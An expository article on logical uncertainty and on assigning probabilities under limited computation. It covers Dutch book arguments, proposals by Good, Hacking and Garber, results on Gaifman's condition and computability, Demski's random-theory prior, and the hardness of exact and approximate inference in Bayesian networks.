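# Logical induction and other methods for assigning probabilities with limited computation

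## Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth or falsity follows from what one already knows, but which one has not worked out. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board may still be unsure whether white can force a win, and mathematicians are unsure in the same way about any conjecture that they will later prove. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of its beliefs at once. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to assign probabilities when time to think is limited. Some methods organise a calculation so that it finishes sooner, or stop it at a deadline and report an estimate. Others track the accuracy of competing forecasters and give more weight to those that have done well. The most general of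 these methods, logical induction, treats the probabilities of mathematical sentences as the prices of shares in a market.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows which program the computer runs may still be unsure what it will output. The output may depend on an input that was set by a coin toss the person did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can settle. Or the program may print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the person has never calculated that digit. An hour of calculation would remove this logical uncertainty, with no need to observe anything.

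Most practical doubts mix the two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may be unsure both how strong the steel in a bridge is and what the equations imply for steel of that strength. Pure mathematics involves only logical uncertainty, but people still want to assign probabilities there. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture but could not say by how much.

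### What the axioms demand

Probability theory rests on three axioms. No probability is negative. A logical truth has probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). Probabilities that obey these axioms are coherent. Observations enter through Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E. Suppose the coin wired to the computer is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads. Heads was certain with the two-headed coin and had probability 1/2 with the fair one, so P(E) is 3/4, and the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to (1 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. To apply the rule, one must already know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. With coins that is easy. With a theory of gravitation it may take years to find out.

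By the axioms, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), since B is true whenever A is. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then arithmetic proves φ, so it also proves "if 1+1=2, then φ", because a conditional with a provable conclusion is itself provable. Hence P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. A coherent reasoner therefore can't give φ a probability of 1/10 in either case.

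The argument assumes that the reasoner knows the axioms of arithmetic, and it applies to every claim that a proof or finite calculation can settle. (Claims that no proof settles are harder still, because no program can compute coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic.) It relies on what philosophers call logical omniscience, the assumption that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Bayes' rule doesn't avoid the problem, because if a theorem T already has probability 1, then P(H | T) equals P(H), and the reasoner learns nothing by proving T.

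As a demand on anyone with limited time, then, coherence asks for the end of all calculation at the start. It is also no help to those who fall short. Someone who gives φ a probability of 1/10 and someone who, on no grounds at all, gives it 99/100 both break the rules, and the axioms do not say which of them is doing better. In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, called the resulting double standard absurd. To be ignorant of the smallest prime above one million, he argued, should be no more irrational than to be ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. (The prime is 1,000,003. To confirm that by hand, one can try to divide it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000.)

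### The Dutch book argument

The case for requiring coherence rests largely on a betting argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The argument treats P(A) as the price at which a person will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who prices "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at 60 cents each will pay $1.20 for both tickets. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If the prices are 40 cents each, a bookie can buy both tickets from the person for 80 cents, and the person again loses 20 cents. A set of bets that are each fair by the person's own prices but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that if no Dutch book can be made against a person's prices, those prices obey the probability axioms.

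The Dutch book argument seems to require only prudence when the bet is on rain, but it requires much more when the bet is on a digit of π. Suppose a person will buy or sell a $1 ticket on φ for 10 cents, and the bookie has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys a ticket for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is not, he sells the person a worthless ticket for 10 cents. A bookie who had peeked at a coin could also win, but that would not be a Dutch book, because the coin might have landed the other way and the person would then have won the bet. The digit could not have been different, so the person loses in every possible world and is irrational by the letter of the argument. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that, under de Finetti's definition,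 a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

So the strength of the argument depends on which worlds count as possible and what the bookie is allowed to know. Early attempts to weaken the argument mainly changed which worlds count as possible.

### Good, Hacking and Garber

The statistician I. J. Good saw this difficulty in his own system. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he found it natural, for betting purposes, to give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that the millionth digit of π, which nobody had then calculated, is a 7. He conceded that under his theory he had to reject that judgment. His original axiom gave equivalent propositions equal probabilities, so he amended it to apply only if "you have seen that" they are equivalent. Under the amended axiom, a theorem gets probability 1 once it is proved. A set of beliefs found to lead to a contradiction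 is "now unreasonable", whereas under the original axiom it had been unreasonable all along. Good thought the change had practical uses. Chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a result because it is very likely true. For example, someone may take a sequence to be near its limit because the last three terms are close together.

The amendment permits 9/10 as well as 1/10, because it imposes no constraint before the proof. It is also vague about how other beliefs should change after the proof. Garber examined a version that Good suggested in later papers, in which a reasoner who learns that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1 and then restores coherence as well as it can. Suppose P(h) was 0.5 and P(h and e) was 0.3. The two numbers must now be equal. The reasoner can cut P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h and e) to 0.5, or move both to 0.6, so the same discovery may lower the probability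 of h, leave it unchanged or raise it.

Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) relaxed the notion of possibility. On his proposal, a logical truth must have probability 1 only for someone who knows that it is true, and a loss counts as sure only relative to what the bettor knows. By this standard, the person who priced φ at 10 cents does not face a sure loss. Garber objected that this approach preserves little of the mathematics of probability and builds the contested notion of knowledge into the foundations. Like Good's proposal, it also does not say what probability a person should assign to a logical truth that they do not know to be true.

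Garber's own proposal keeps the axioms but uses a smaller language. He came to it through a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised about old evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Evidence that is already certain has probability 1, so by Bayes' rule it cannot raise the probability of anything. Yet Einstein's confidence in his theory surely rose. In Garber's view, Einstein had learned the logical fact that the theory entails the anomaly.

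Garber lets a reasoner learn such facts by considering only the few sentences that matter to the problem and treating "h entails e" as one of them, a unit with no internal structure. Any assignment of true and false to these sentences then counts as a possible world, so coherence no longer forces "h entails e" to have probability 0 or 1. To preserve some of the meaning of "entails", he requires e to be true in every world with positive probability where h and "h entails e" are both true. Here is his numerical example, in which e is already certain.

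| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Initially, P(h) is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the reasoner discovers the entailment, the right-hand column drops out, and P(h) becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Old evidence has thus raised the probability of h through ordinary Bayesian updating.

Garber's proposal is the most finished of the early ones, but it leaves a good deal unsolved. The reasoner must know every tautology of the small language, meaning every compound sentence that is true however truth values are assigned to its basic sentences. The obvious way to check for a tautology is a truth table, which doubles in length with each added basic sentence and has over a trillion rows at forty. The starting probabilities are also unconstrained. If P(h) = 0.4 and P(h entails e) = 0.4, Garber's construction allows the probability that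 both are true to be anything from 0 to 0.4, so learning that h entails e can change the probability of h to any value from 0 to 1. The probability of h rises exactly when the entailment is more likely given h than given its negation, and Garber admitted that he could find no illuminating account of when to expect that.

### Standards for an unfinished thinker

All three proposals allow a person to assign a probability of one tenth to a given value of a digit of π, but none implies that they should. Justifying that choice requires a way to rank reasoners who have not finished thinking, and there is no agreed test for this. Garrabrant and his co-authors list twelve properties that various writers have wanted, including coherence, calibration and resistance to Dutch books. Learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from past data, adds another measure, called regret.

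A reasoner with limited computation can still aim to approach coherence. Suppose a program prints a single number, and consider the claims that it prints 0 on input 7 and that it prints 1 on input 7. Prices of 100% on both claims add up to 200%, and a reasoner who notices that the claims exclude each other should bring the sum down to 100% or less before running the program. A guarantee of coherence in the long run does not ensure this, since a reasoner could keep both prices at 100% until the answer arrives and only then correct them.

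A reasoner is well calibrated if about a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p turn out to be true. If it gives 30% to each of 200 claims, about 60 of them should be true. If 160 are true, the reasoner is poorly calibrated, and its 30% tells us very little about how likely such claims are.

Computing regret requires a score for each forecast, usually the logarithmic loss −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A forecast of 0.9 on the right answer gives a loss of 0.105, a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.693 and a forecast of 0.01 gives 4.6. Being certain of the wrong answer, which puts probability 0 on the right one, gives an infinite loss. An expert is any rule that issues predictions and can be scored. A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert it is compared with. For example, if 50 of 100 claims are true, a forecaster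 that assigns 0.5 to every claim has a total loss of 69.3. An expert that assigns 0.9 to fifty of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other fifty, of which 5 are true, has a total loss of 32.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster has a regret of 36.8.

The remaining standard returns to the Dutch book but limits the bookie's computing power. Nobody can avoid every loss to an opponent who happens to have calculated a digit, but one can hope to avoid losing without end to an opponent with limited computing power. A trader exploits a set of prices if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while the possible losses stay bounded. Winning ninety cents on one digit is therefore not exploitation, but winning fifty cents every day forever is, if the trader never has more than $5 at risk.

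"Limited" computation here means computation in polynomial time. A task is computable if some program always completes it, however long that takes. It is computable in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below a constant times a fixed power of n, where n is the size of the problem or, for a trader, the number of the day. At n = 100, a program that needs n³ steps needs a million, which take about a millisecond on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. A program that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. Polynomial time also includes impractically slow programs, such as one that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps, and Garrabrant and his co-authors say that their definition does not depend on this particular boundary.

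The standards are easier to tell apart when applied to the most cautious policy, which is to answer one half to every open claim. A forecaster that follows it is never confidently wrong, and its loss on any single answer is at most 0.693. Suppose that on each day n the question is whether 3ⁿ ends in the digit 1. The last digits repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so the answer is yes on every fourth day. After 1,000 days the cautious forecaster has a total loss of 693, while an expert that has spotted the cycle and puts 0.99 on the right answer has a total loss of 10. A trader that buys at 50 cents on every fourth day and sells at 50 cents on the others is $500 ahead, and if the answers come out within ten days, it never has more than $5 at stake. It only needs to check whether 4 divides n to choose each trade.

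The policy is also incoherent. For the ten possible values of a digit of π, it gives probabilities that add up to 5 instead of 1. Its calibration depends on which questions it is asked. It is poorly calibrated on the powers of 3, because it gives each claim a probability of one half when only a quarter of them are true. But if the questioner pairs every claim with its negation, exactly half of the claims are true. The forecaster is then perfectly calibrated on both day 1 and day 1,000, even though it still hasn't learned the cycle.

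## Why a coherent distribution over arithmetic cannot be computed

A forecaster that answers one half to everything ignores how claims bear on one another. A coherent distribution over all sentences, fixed in advance, would take this into account, but no program can compute probabilities from one if the language includes arithmetic. This is true even if the program may be very slow, provided that it always finishes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted something close to such a computable distribution, according to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026). He asked for a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and for probabilities that a reasoner could actually obtain, and he compared a system of inductive logic to the design of a learning machine. His two demands conflict because scientific hypotheses involve numbers, so a language that can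 express them must include arithmetic.

### Gaifman's condition

Sentences of arithmetic can contain the quantifiers "for every number x" and "there is a number x". The probability axioms cover "A or B", but no finite sentence lists infinitely many alternatives, so the axioms leave it open how the probability of "some x has property F" depends on the probabilities of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that closes the gap:

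P(some x has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

Let F(x) be the claim that toss x of a fair coin lands heads. The probability of at least one head is 1/2 after one toss, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. The limit is 1, so the condition gives probability 1 to "some x has F". Applied to negations, the condition also makes the probability of "every x has F" the limit of P(F(0) and … and F(n)), which is 0 here. The condition is very natural if 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only things that x can refer to.

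Gaifman and Marc Snir built a framework on the condition in 1982. They added empirical predicates, such as "the xth swan is white", to the language of arithmetic. The symbols of arithmetic keep their ordinary meaning in every possible world, so worlds differ only in empirical matters. A probability function must give 1 to any sentence true in all these worlds, give the claim that one of two incompatible sentences is true the sum of their probabilities, and obey Gaifman's condition. Every true sentence of arithmetic therefore has probability 1 and every false one 0, so the reasoner can be uncertain only about empirical matters.

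### The conflict with Tarski's theorem

Mercier and colleagues prove that no such function is even arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic specifies its values. Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability, since every computable function is definable and so are many functions that no program computes.

The proof uses a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Logicians assign a code number to each sentence, so that formulas about numbers can describe sentences. Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If such a formula existed, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of that sentence's own code number. The sentence would be true if and only if it was not true.

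Suppose a formula defined a Gaifman-Snir function P by giving, for each sentence and each n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. One could then write a second formula that holds of a sentence of arithmetic when, for every n, the nth fraction is within 1/2ⁿ of 1. This second formula would hold of exactly the sentences of arithmetic with probability 1, which are the true ones. By Tarski's theorem, no such formula exists, so no formula defines P.

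Gaifman and Snir knew of the difficulty. They proposed counting P as definable if its values are definable on simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 3 is white and swan 5 is not", because those values determine all the rest. Mercier and his co-authors object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, and the point of the rich language was to have probabilities for more than that.

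Giving up the fixed meaning of the arithmetical symbols does not help either if P must still satisfy Gaifman's condition. Suppose P must add properly and give probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, but need not give 1 to other truths. Take a sentence of the form "some x has F", where a finite calculation can check F for any given number. If the sentence is true, one of its instances is provable, so the sentence has probability 1. If it is false, every instance is refutable, so every finite "or" of instances has probability 0. By Gaifman's condition, the sentence's probability is the limit of these, which is also 0. P therefore agrees with the truth on all sentences with one quantifier. Repeating the step for each further quantifier shows that P gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

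### Provability in place of truth

The remaining option is to drop the condition and tie probability to proof alone. P must give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences are incompatible, the probability that at least one of them is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that, if the axioms are consistent, there are sentences they neither prove nor refute. P may give those sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

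Mercier and colleagues show that definable functions of this kind exist. The construction goes through a list of all sentences, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, and accepting its negation if they do. The result is a complete and consistent theory, and P assigns 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to all others. Starting from different empirical claims yields different theories, and averaging their probability functions, say with weights 0.3 and 0.7, yields intermediate probabilities that Bayes' rule can update.

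These probabilities are definable, but a program can find them only in the limit. It can guess that a sentence is not refutable and revise the guess if it finds a refutation. The guesses for each sentence eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell when. Mercier and his co-authors consider this too weak to be useful. A statistician who relies on large samples usually has some idea of how fast the error shrinks, whereas here the current guess may be off by any amount for any length of time.

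### Two sets that no program separates

No construction, however clever, can make a coherent P computable, and the full argument for this depends on programs that never stop. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, but this alone doesn't rule out a computable P, because P may also give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) instead cites the fact that a coherent P gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "computation f outputs x". That fact is not enough either, since a program could find the output by running f if f were guaranteed to stop.

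When run with their own text as the input, some programs print 1 and stop, some print 0 and stop, and the rest do something else or run forever. A separator is a procedure that always finishes, answering "yes" for every program that prints 1 and stops, and "no" for every program that prints 0 and stops. It can give either answer for any other program.

A computable P would give us a separator. For any program e, let S be the sentence "e, run on its own text, prints 1 and stops". If e prints 1 and stops, the record of its run can be turned into a proof of S, so P(S) = 1. If e prints 0 and stops, the record can be turned into a refutation of S, so P(S) = 0. The separator computes P(S) to within 1/4 and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.

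But there is no separator. If there were, a program D could run it on whatever text D receives and print the opposite answer, 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". When D runs on its own text, it must stop, because the separator always finishes. If D prints 1, the separator's answer for D is "yes", so D prints 0. If D prints 0, the answer is "no", so D prints 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no program computes P.

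The argument requires only that P assign probability 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences. It does not use the rule for adding probabilities, and it shows that P cannot be computed even to within 1/4.

Producing better and better lower bounds on the coherent probability of every sentence is as hard as computing those probabilities to any accuracy, because a lower bound on P(not A) gives an upper bound on P(A). For example, if P(A) is at least 0.30 and P(not A) is at least 0.69, then P(A) lies between 0.30 and 0.31.

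### Random theories and general laws

A program can still approach a coherent distribution without reaching it. *Logical Prior Probability* (Abram Demski, 2012) constructs such a distribution from random theories. A random process generates sentences one at a time from a simple grammar that favours short ones, and adds each sentence to the theory unless it contradicts those already there. The process never ends, and P(S) is the probability that it adds S at some point.

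In a small version, suppose the grammar produces only four sentences, each with probability 1/4: "A", "not A", "A and B", and "not both A and B". If the first draw is "A" or "A and B", the theory will contain A. If it is "not both A and B", A and its negation are equally likely to be added next. So P(A) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8, and the same calculation gives P(not A) = 3/8 and P(A and B) = 3/8. P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, and "A and B" is no more probable than A, although sentences are drawn without regard to either rule. In the full version, a theorem can never contradict the theory, so it is eventually added and has probability 1.

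A long enough search will find any contradiction, but no program can confirm in general that a theory has none, so Demski estimates P(A) by sampling. The program builds random theories one at a time, stopping each when it contains A or its negation. Each time the program draws a sentence, it searches for a contradiction for t steps, and t increases by one with each new theory. The estimate is the fraction of theories that contain A, with the counts for A and its negation each starting at 1. If 68 of the first 98 theories contain A, the estimate is 69/100. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rare and the estimate converges to P(A). By the separation argument, no program can compute how far the estimate still is from P(A).

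Demski concedes that under his distribution a general law need not become certain as more of its instances prove true. Suppose "every x has F" has probability 0.1. Suppose another 0.1 belongs to theories that contain F(0), F(1) and all other instances together with "some x lacks F". These theories are consistent, because a proof of contradiction could use only finitely many of the instances. The remaining 0.8 belongs to theories in which some particular instance fails. As more instances prove true, they rule out more of the theories in this last group, and the probability of the law approaches 0.1/0.2, or one half.

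Gaifman's condition excludes those odd theories and so sends the probability to 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther, 2012) adopts it. The paper lists the properties a prior should have, including the confirmation of general laws, and proves that some probabilities have them all. For each sentence that is true in some world where every object has a name, such a construction chooses one of those worlds, then gives the chosen worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Each chosen world obeys Gaifman's condition, so the average does too. This proves that the probabilities exist, but no program can find the worlds.

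A Π₁ sentence says that every number has some property that a finite calculation can check for each number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A Π₂ sentence says that for every number x there is some number y for which a calculation can confirm a given relation between the two. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it says that for every x there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Suppose a program's probabilities converge to a limit that meets some plausible coherence conditions and gives probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence. Then for any threshold above 0, some true Π₂ sentence has a limiting probability below it. Will Sawin and Demski proved this in 2013, in a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in 2014.

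If a Π₂ sentence is false, there is a number k for which no y works. The claim that no y works for k is a true Π₁ sentence, so it has limiting probability 1, and the Π₂ sentence it contradicts has limiting probability 0. If every true Π₂ sentence had a limiting probability of at least 0.01, a program could guess "true" whenever the current estimate was above 0.005, and its guesses would eventually be right for every Π₂ sentence. No program can do this, even if it may revise each answer any finite number of times, by a standard result of computability theory.

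Over arithmetic, Gaifman's condition gives every true Π₂ sentence probability 1, so no program's estimates can converge to the probabilities that Hutter and his co-authors propose. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this proposal as one that fails their requirement that a method be computable. Demski's distribution can be approximated, but it therefore leaves some general laws in doubt forever.

### Finite lists, smaller languages and changing probabilities

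Gaifman later suggested a more modest approach, which Demski describes. Probabilities apply only to a finite set of sentences and need to agree only with deductions that stay inside the set. For example, Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, which later mathematicians disproved. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implied that 0 = 1, but only through calculations he had never done.

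Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) develops a similar approach, with an algorithm meant to be fast enough to run. The approach relaxes logical consistency to suit a reasoner with limited resources, but is intended to preserve useful inferences and correct updating on evidence. The reasoner assigns probabilities to finitely many sentences, instead of using a global distribution, and the assignment is consistent only locally, among sentences whose relations the reasoner has worked out.

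Checking small groups of sentences takes much less work than checking all of them together. Forty sentences form only 780 pairs, while their truth table has about a trillion rows. But local checks miss some errors. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 1/2, and for each pair the assignment makes it certain that exactly one of the two is true. Each pair is coherent on its own, but the three together are not, because if B and C both have the opposite truth value to A, they must have the same truth value as each other. A reasoner that also checks triples will find this error, but it may miss errors that involve more sentences.

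One way to keep coherence exact is to restrict the language. If there are only finitely many yes-or-no variables, a finite table can hold the entire distribution. Another option is to keep arithmetic but require a bound on every quantifier, as in "every even number between 2 and 1,000", so that a finite calculation settles each purely arithmetical sentence. Mercier and colleagues call this restriction draconian because it excludes Goldbach's conjecture and every other law about all numbers.

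The other option is to keep the language and let the probabilities change with thinking time, so a sentence's probability may differ between stage n and stage n + 1. Convergence to a coherent limit does not constrain any single stage, so *Inductive Coherence* adds a requirement about patterns. Suppose a fast program lists groups of sentences, and Peano arithmetic proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true. Then, for large n, the probabilities at stage n for the nth group must add up to nearly 1, even if the proofs are too long to find by then. A version of Demski's random theories that starts from the axioms of Peano arithmetic meets this requirement.

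Such a method must eventually give the ten possible values of the nth digit of π probabilities that add up to about 1, whereas the cautious forecaster's add up to 5. The requirement doesn't make each probability approach one tenth, so a method could satisfy it while staying nearly certain, for no reason, that every late digit is a 7. The prices of logical inductors also converge to a coherent limit, but logical inductors must learn how often each digit occurs as well.

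## Computing probabilities in a Bayesian network

A full table for a coherent distribution over 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. A Bayesian network represents such a distribution with one small table per variable.

The network begins with a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are the variables, and arrows run between some of them, with no path along the arrows that returns to its start. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y. Each node has a conditional table, which gives the probability of each value of the variable for every combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of a complete set of values, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

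P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of its parents' values. Thirty such variables with at most three parents each therefore need at most 240 probabilities. Any choice of these probabilities gives a coherent distribution. But the modeller must assume that each variable, given its parents' values, is independent of every other variable that isn't its descendant.

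Suppose A is heavy rain overnight, B is a high river in the morning and C is a flood alarm sounding. The arrows run from A to B and from B to C, so the rain affects the alarm only through the river. Let P(A) = 0.3. The river is high with probability 0.8 after heavy rain and 0.2 otherwise, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the river is high and 0.1 if it is not.

### Variable elimination

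With three variables, one could write out all eight rows of the full table and add up the relevant ones. Variable elimination avoids this by removing one variable at a time. To find the probability that the alarm sounds, first remove the rain:

P(B) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Then remove the river:

P(C) = 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.404.

The method also works against the direction of the arrows, for example to find the probability that it rained given that the alarm is sounding. Removing the river variable gives the probability of an alarm after rain, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and without rain, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.222 and 0.182, which again add up to 0.404. So P(A | C) = 0.222/0.404, or about 0.55.

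To eliminate a variable, one multiplies all the tables that contain it, sums the product over the variable's values, and replaces the old tables with the result. On a chain of 30 variables, each of the 29 eliminations takes four multiplications, so the computation takes 116 multiplications and avoids building a table with a billion rows.

The answer is exactly right for the given model, but the method does not ensure that the model is right. Suppose the town has a second alarm, and the modeller gives it its own arrow from the river and the same table as the first. When one alarm sounds, the river is high with probability 0.342/0.404, or about 0.85. When both sound, the model gives 0.98. But if the second alarm is wired to the first and repeats it, the right answer is still 0.85. Every step of the calculation is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. A record of outcomes would,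 because the river would be high on only about 85 of every 100 mornings when both alarms sounded.

### Treewidth

The order of elimination can greatly affect how large the tables get. Suppose one cause has 20 separate effects, and we want the probability of one of them. If we eliminate the cause first, we have to multiply all the tables into one over 21 variables, with about two million rows. If we eliminate the other effects first, no table has more than two variables.

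The width of an order is the number of variables in the largest table it involves, minus one. The treewidth of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves. A chain has treewidth 1. With n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, elimination in the best order takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. For 30 variables, that is 480 steps at treewidth 3 and about 63 million at treewidth 20.

Finding the best order in which to eliminate variables is itself NP-hard, as *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* notes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Programs therefore choose the order by rules of thumb, such as always eliminating the variable that would produce the smallest table.

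A network that takes few numbers to specify can still have a large treewidth. For example, a network might have 900 binary variables in a 30 by 30 grid, where each variable's parents are its neighbours above and to the left. Its tables hold at most 3,600 numbers in total, but its treewidth is at least 30, so every elimination order produces a table with more than two billion rows.

### Logical relations and the cost of exact answers

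A Bayesian network can also include logical relations through deterministic nodes, whose probability tables contain only zeros and ones. For example, the node for "A and B" has probability 1 if both parents are true and 0 in the other three cases.

With such nodes, a network can encode any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

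Give x, y and z nodes without parents and probability 1/2 each. Add a deterministic node for each bracket, then nodes that join the brackets with "and", ending in a node F for the whole formula. Only two of the eight assignments make the formula true, one with x and z true and y false, the other with only y true. So P(F) = 2/8 = 0.25. (Treating the brackets as independent would give 27/64, or 0.42.)

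For a formula F with n variables, P(F) is the number of assignments that make F true, divided by 2ⁿ. It is above 0 exactly when F has at least one such assignment. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard even with at most three variables in each clause. The network that encodes F stays small, with 899 nodes for 100 variables and 400 clauses, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve satisfiability fast.

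The tables determine P(F), but the person who wrote them may not know its value. Like Garber's small language, a Bayesian network therefore assumes logical omniscience.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, this result applies to arbitrary networks in which any set of nodes may be observed, and it concerns the worst case, so some classes of network still allow faster methods. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* reports that the problem stays hard under various restrictions on the shape of the graph.

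*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1996) shows that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no "not". Making every variable true always satisfies a monotone formula, so it is easy to tell whether P(F) is above 0, but its value is still hard to find. The same is true of Horn formulas, whose brackets each contain at most one variable without a "not". Roth's result also covers approximate counting.

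Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. According to the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, estimating a posterior probability to within any fixed absolute error below 0.5, or to within a constant factor, is NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, and no fast method can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

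We can see why by adding a fair coin Y to the network for a formula with n variables, along with a node E that we observe to be true. If Y is heads, E is true exactly when the formula is. If Y is tails, E is true with probability 1/4ⁿ. If no assignment satisfies the formula, Y must be tails, so P(Y is heads | E) = 0. If at least one assignment satisfies it, E is at least 2ⁿ times as likely under heads as under tails. With 20 variables, the posterior probability of heads is at least 0.999999. An estimate with an error below 0.49 would distinguish the two cases and so decide satisfiability.

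This construction has only one observed node, but it requires a table entry extremely close to 0. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, likewise state that their hardness result holds even with a single observed node if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

### Sampling

Sampling works well when the observations are not too improbable. The program uses the tables to draw a value for each variable, starting with the variable's parents, and discards any sample that doesn't match the observations. In 10,000 samples of the flood network, the alarm sounds in about 4,040, and rain has fallen in about 2,220 of those, so the estimated probability of rain given the alarm is 0.55. The error is below 0.016 about 95% of the time, and halving this bound takes four times as many samples.

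Chavez and Cooper's *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* describes BN-RAS, a scheme that computes posterior probabilities to within a chosen absolute or relative error, with high probability. Its running time depends on the network. If every table entry lies between 0.1 and 0.9, at least one sample in a hundred will match any two observed variables, however large the network is. With ten observed variables, the fraction may be as low as one in ten billion.

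This failure is easy to spot, since the program can report how many samples it kept. It is harder to tell a tiny probability from 0. If exactly one assignment of 40 variables satisfies a formula F, a sampler will probably not find it in a million draws, and the result will look the same as if no assignment satisfied F. A million failures are evidence that P(F) is below about three in a million, but not that it is 0. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) points out that the number of samples needed for a given relative error is finite only if the probability is above 0, and that deciding whether it is above 0 is NP-hard. So one can't in general work out in advance how long to sample.

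Gibbs sampling, another method, doesn't discard samples. It keeps the observed values fixed and redraws the other variables one at a time, given the current values of the rest. Deterministic nodes can prevent it from reaching some of the possible states. For example, if two variables must be equal and both are currently false, redrawing either one alone always gives false again. The estimated probability that they are true then stays at 0 however long the sampler runs, and the error shows up only if another run starts with both variables true.

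### Loopy belief propagation and variational methods

Belief propagation passes small tables, called messages, between neighbouring variables. In the flood example, the pair 0.74 and 0.26 is the message from the river variable to the rain variable. Each message combines the messages that its sender received from its other neighbours. If the links form a tree, one pass in towards a chosen variable and one pass back out give the exact probabilities for every variable.

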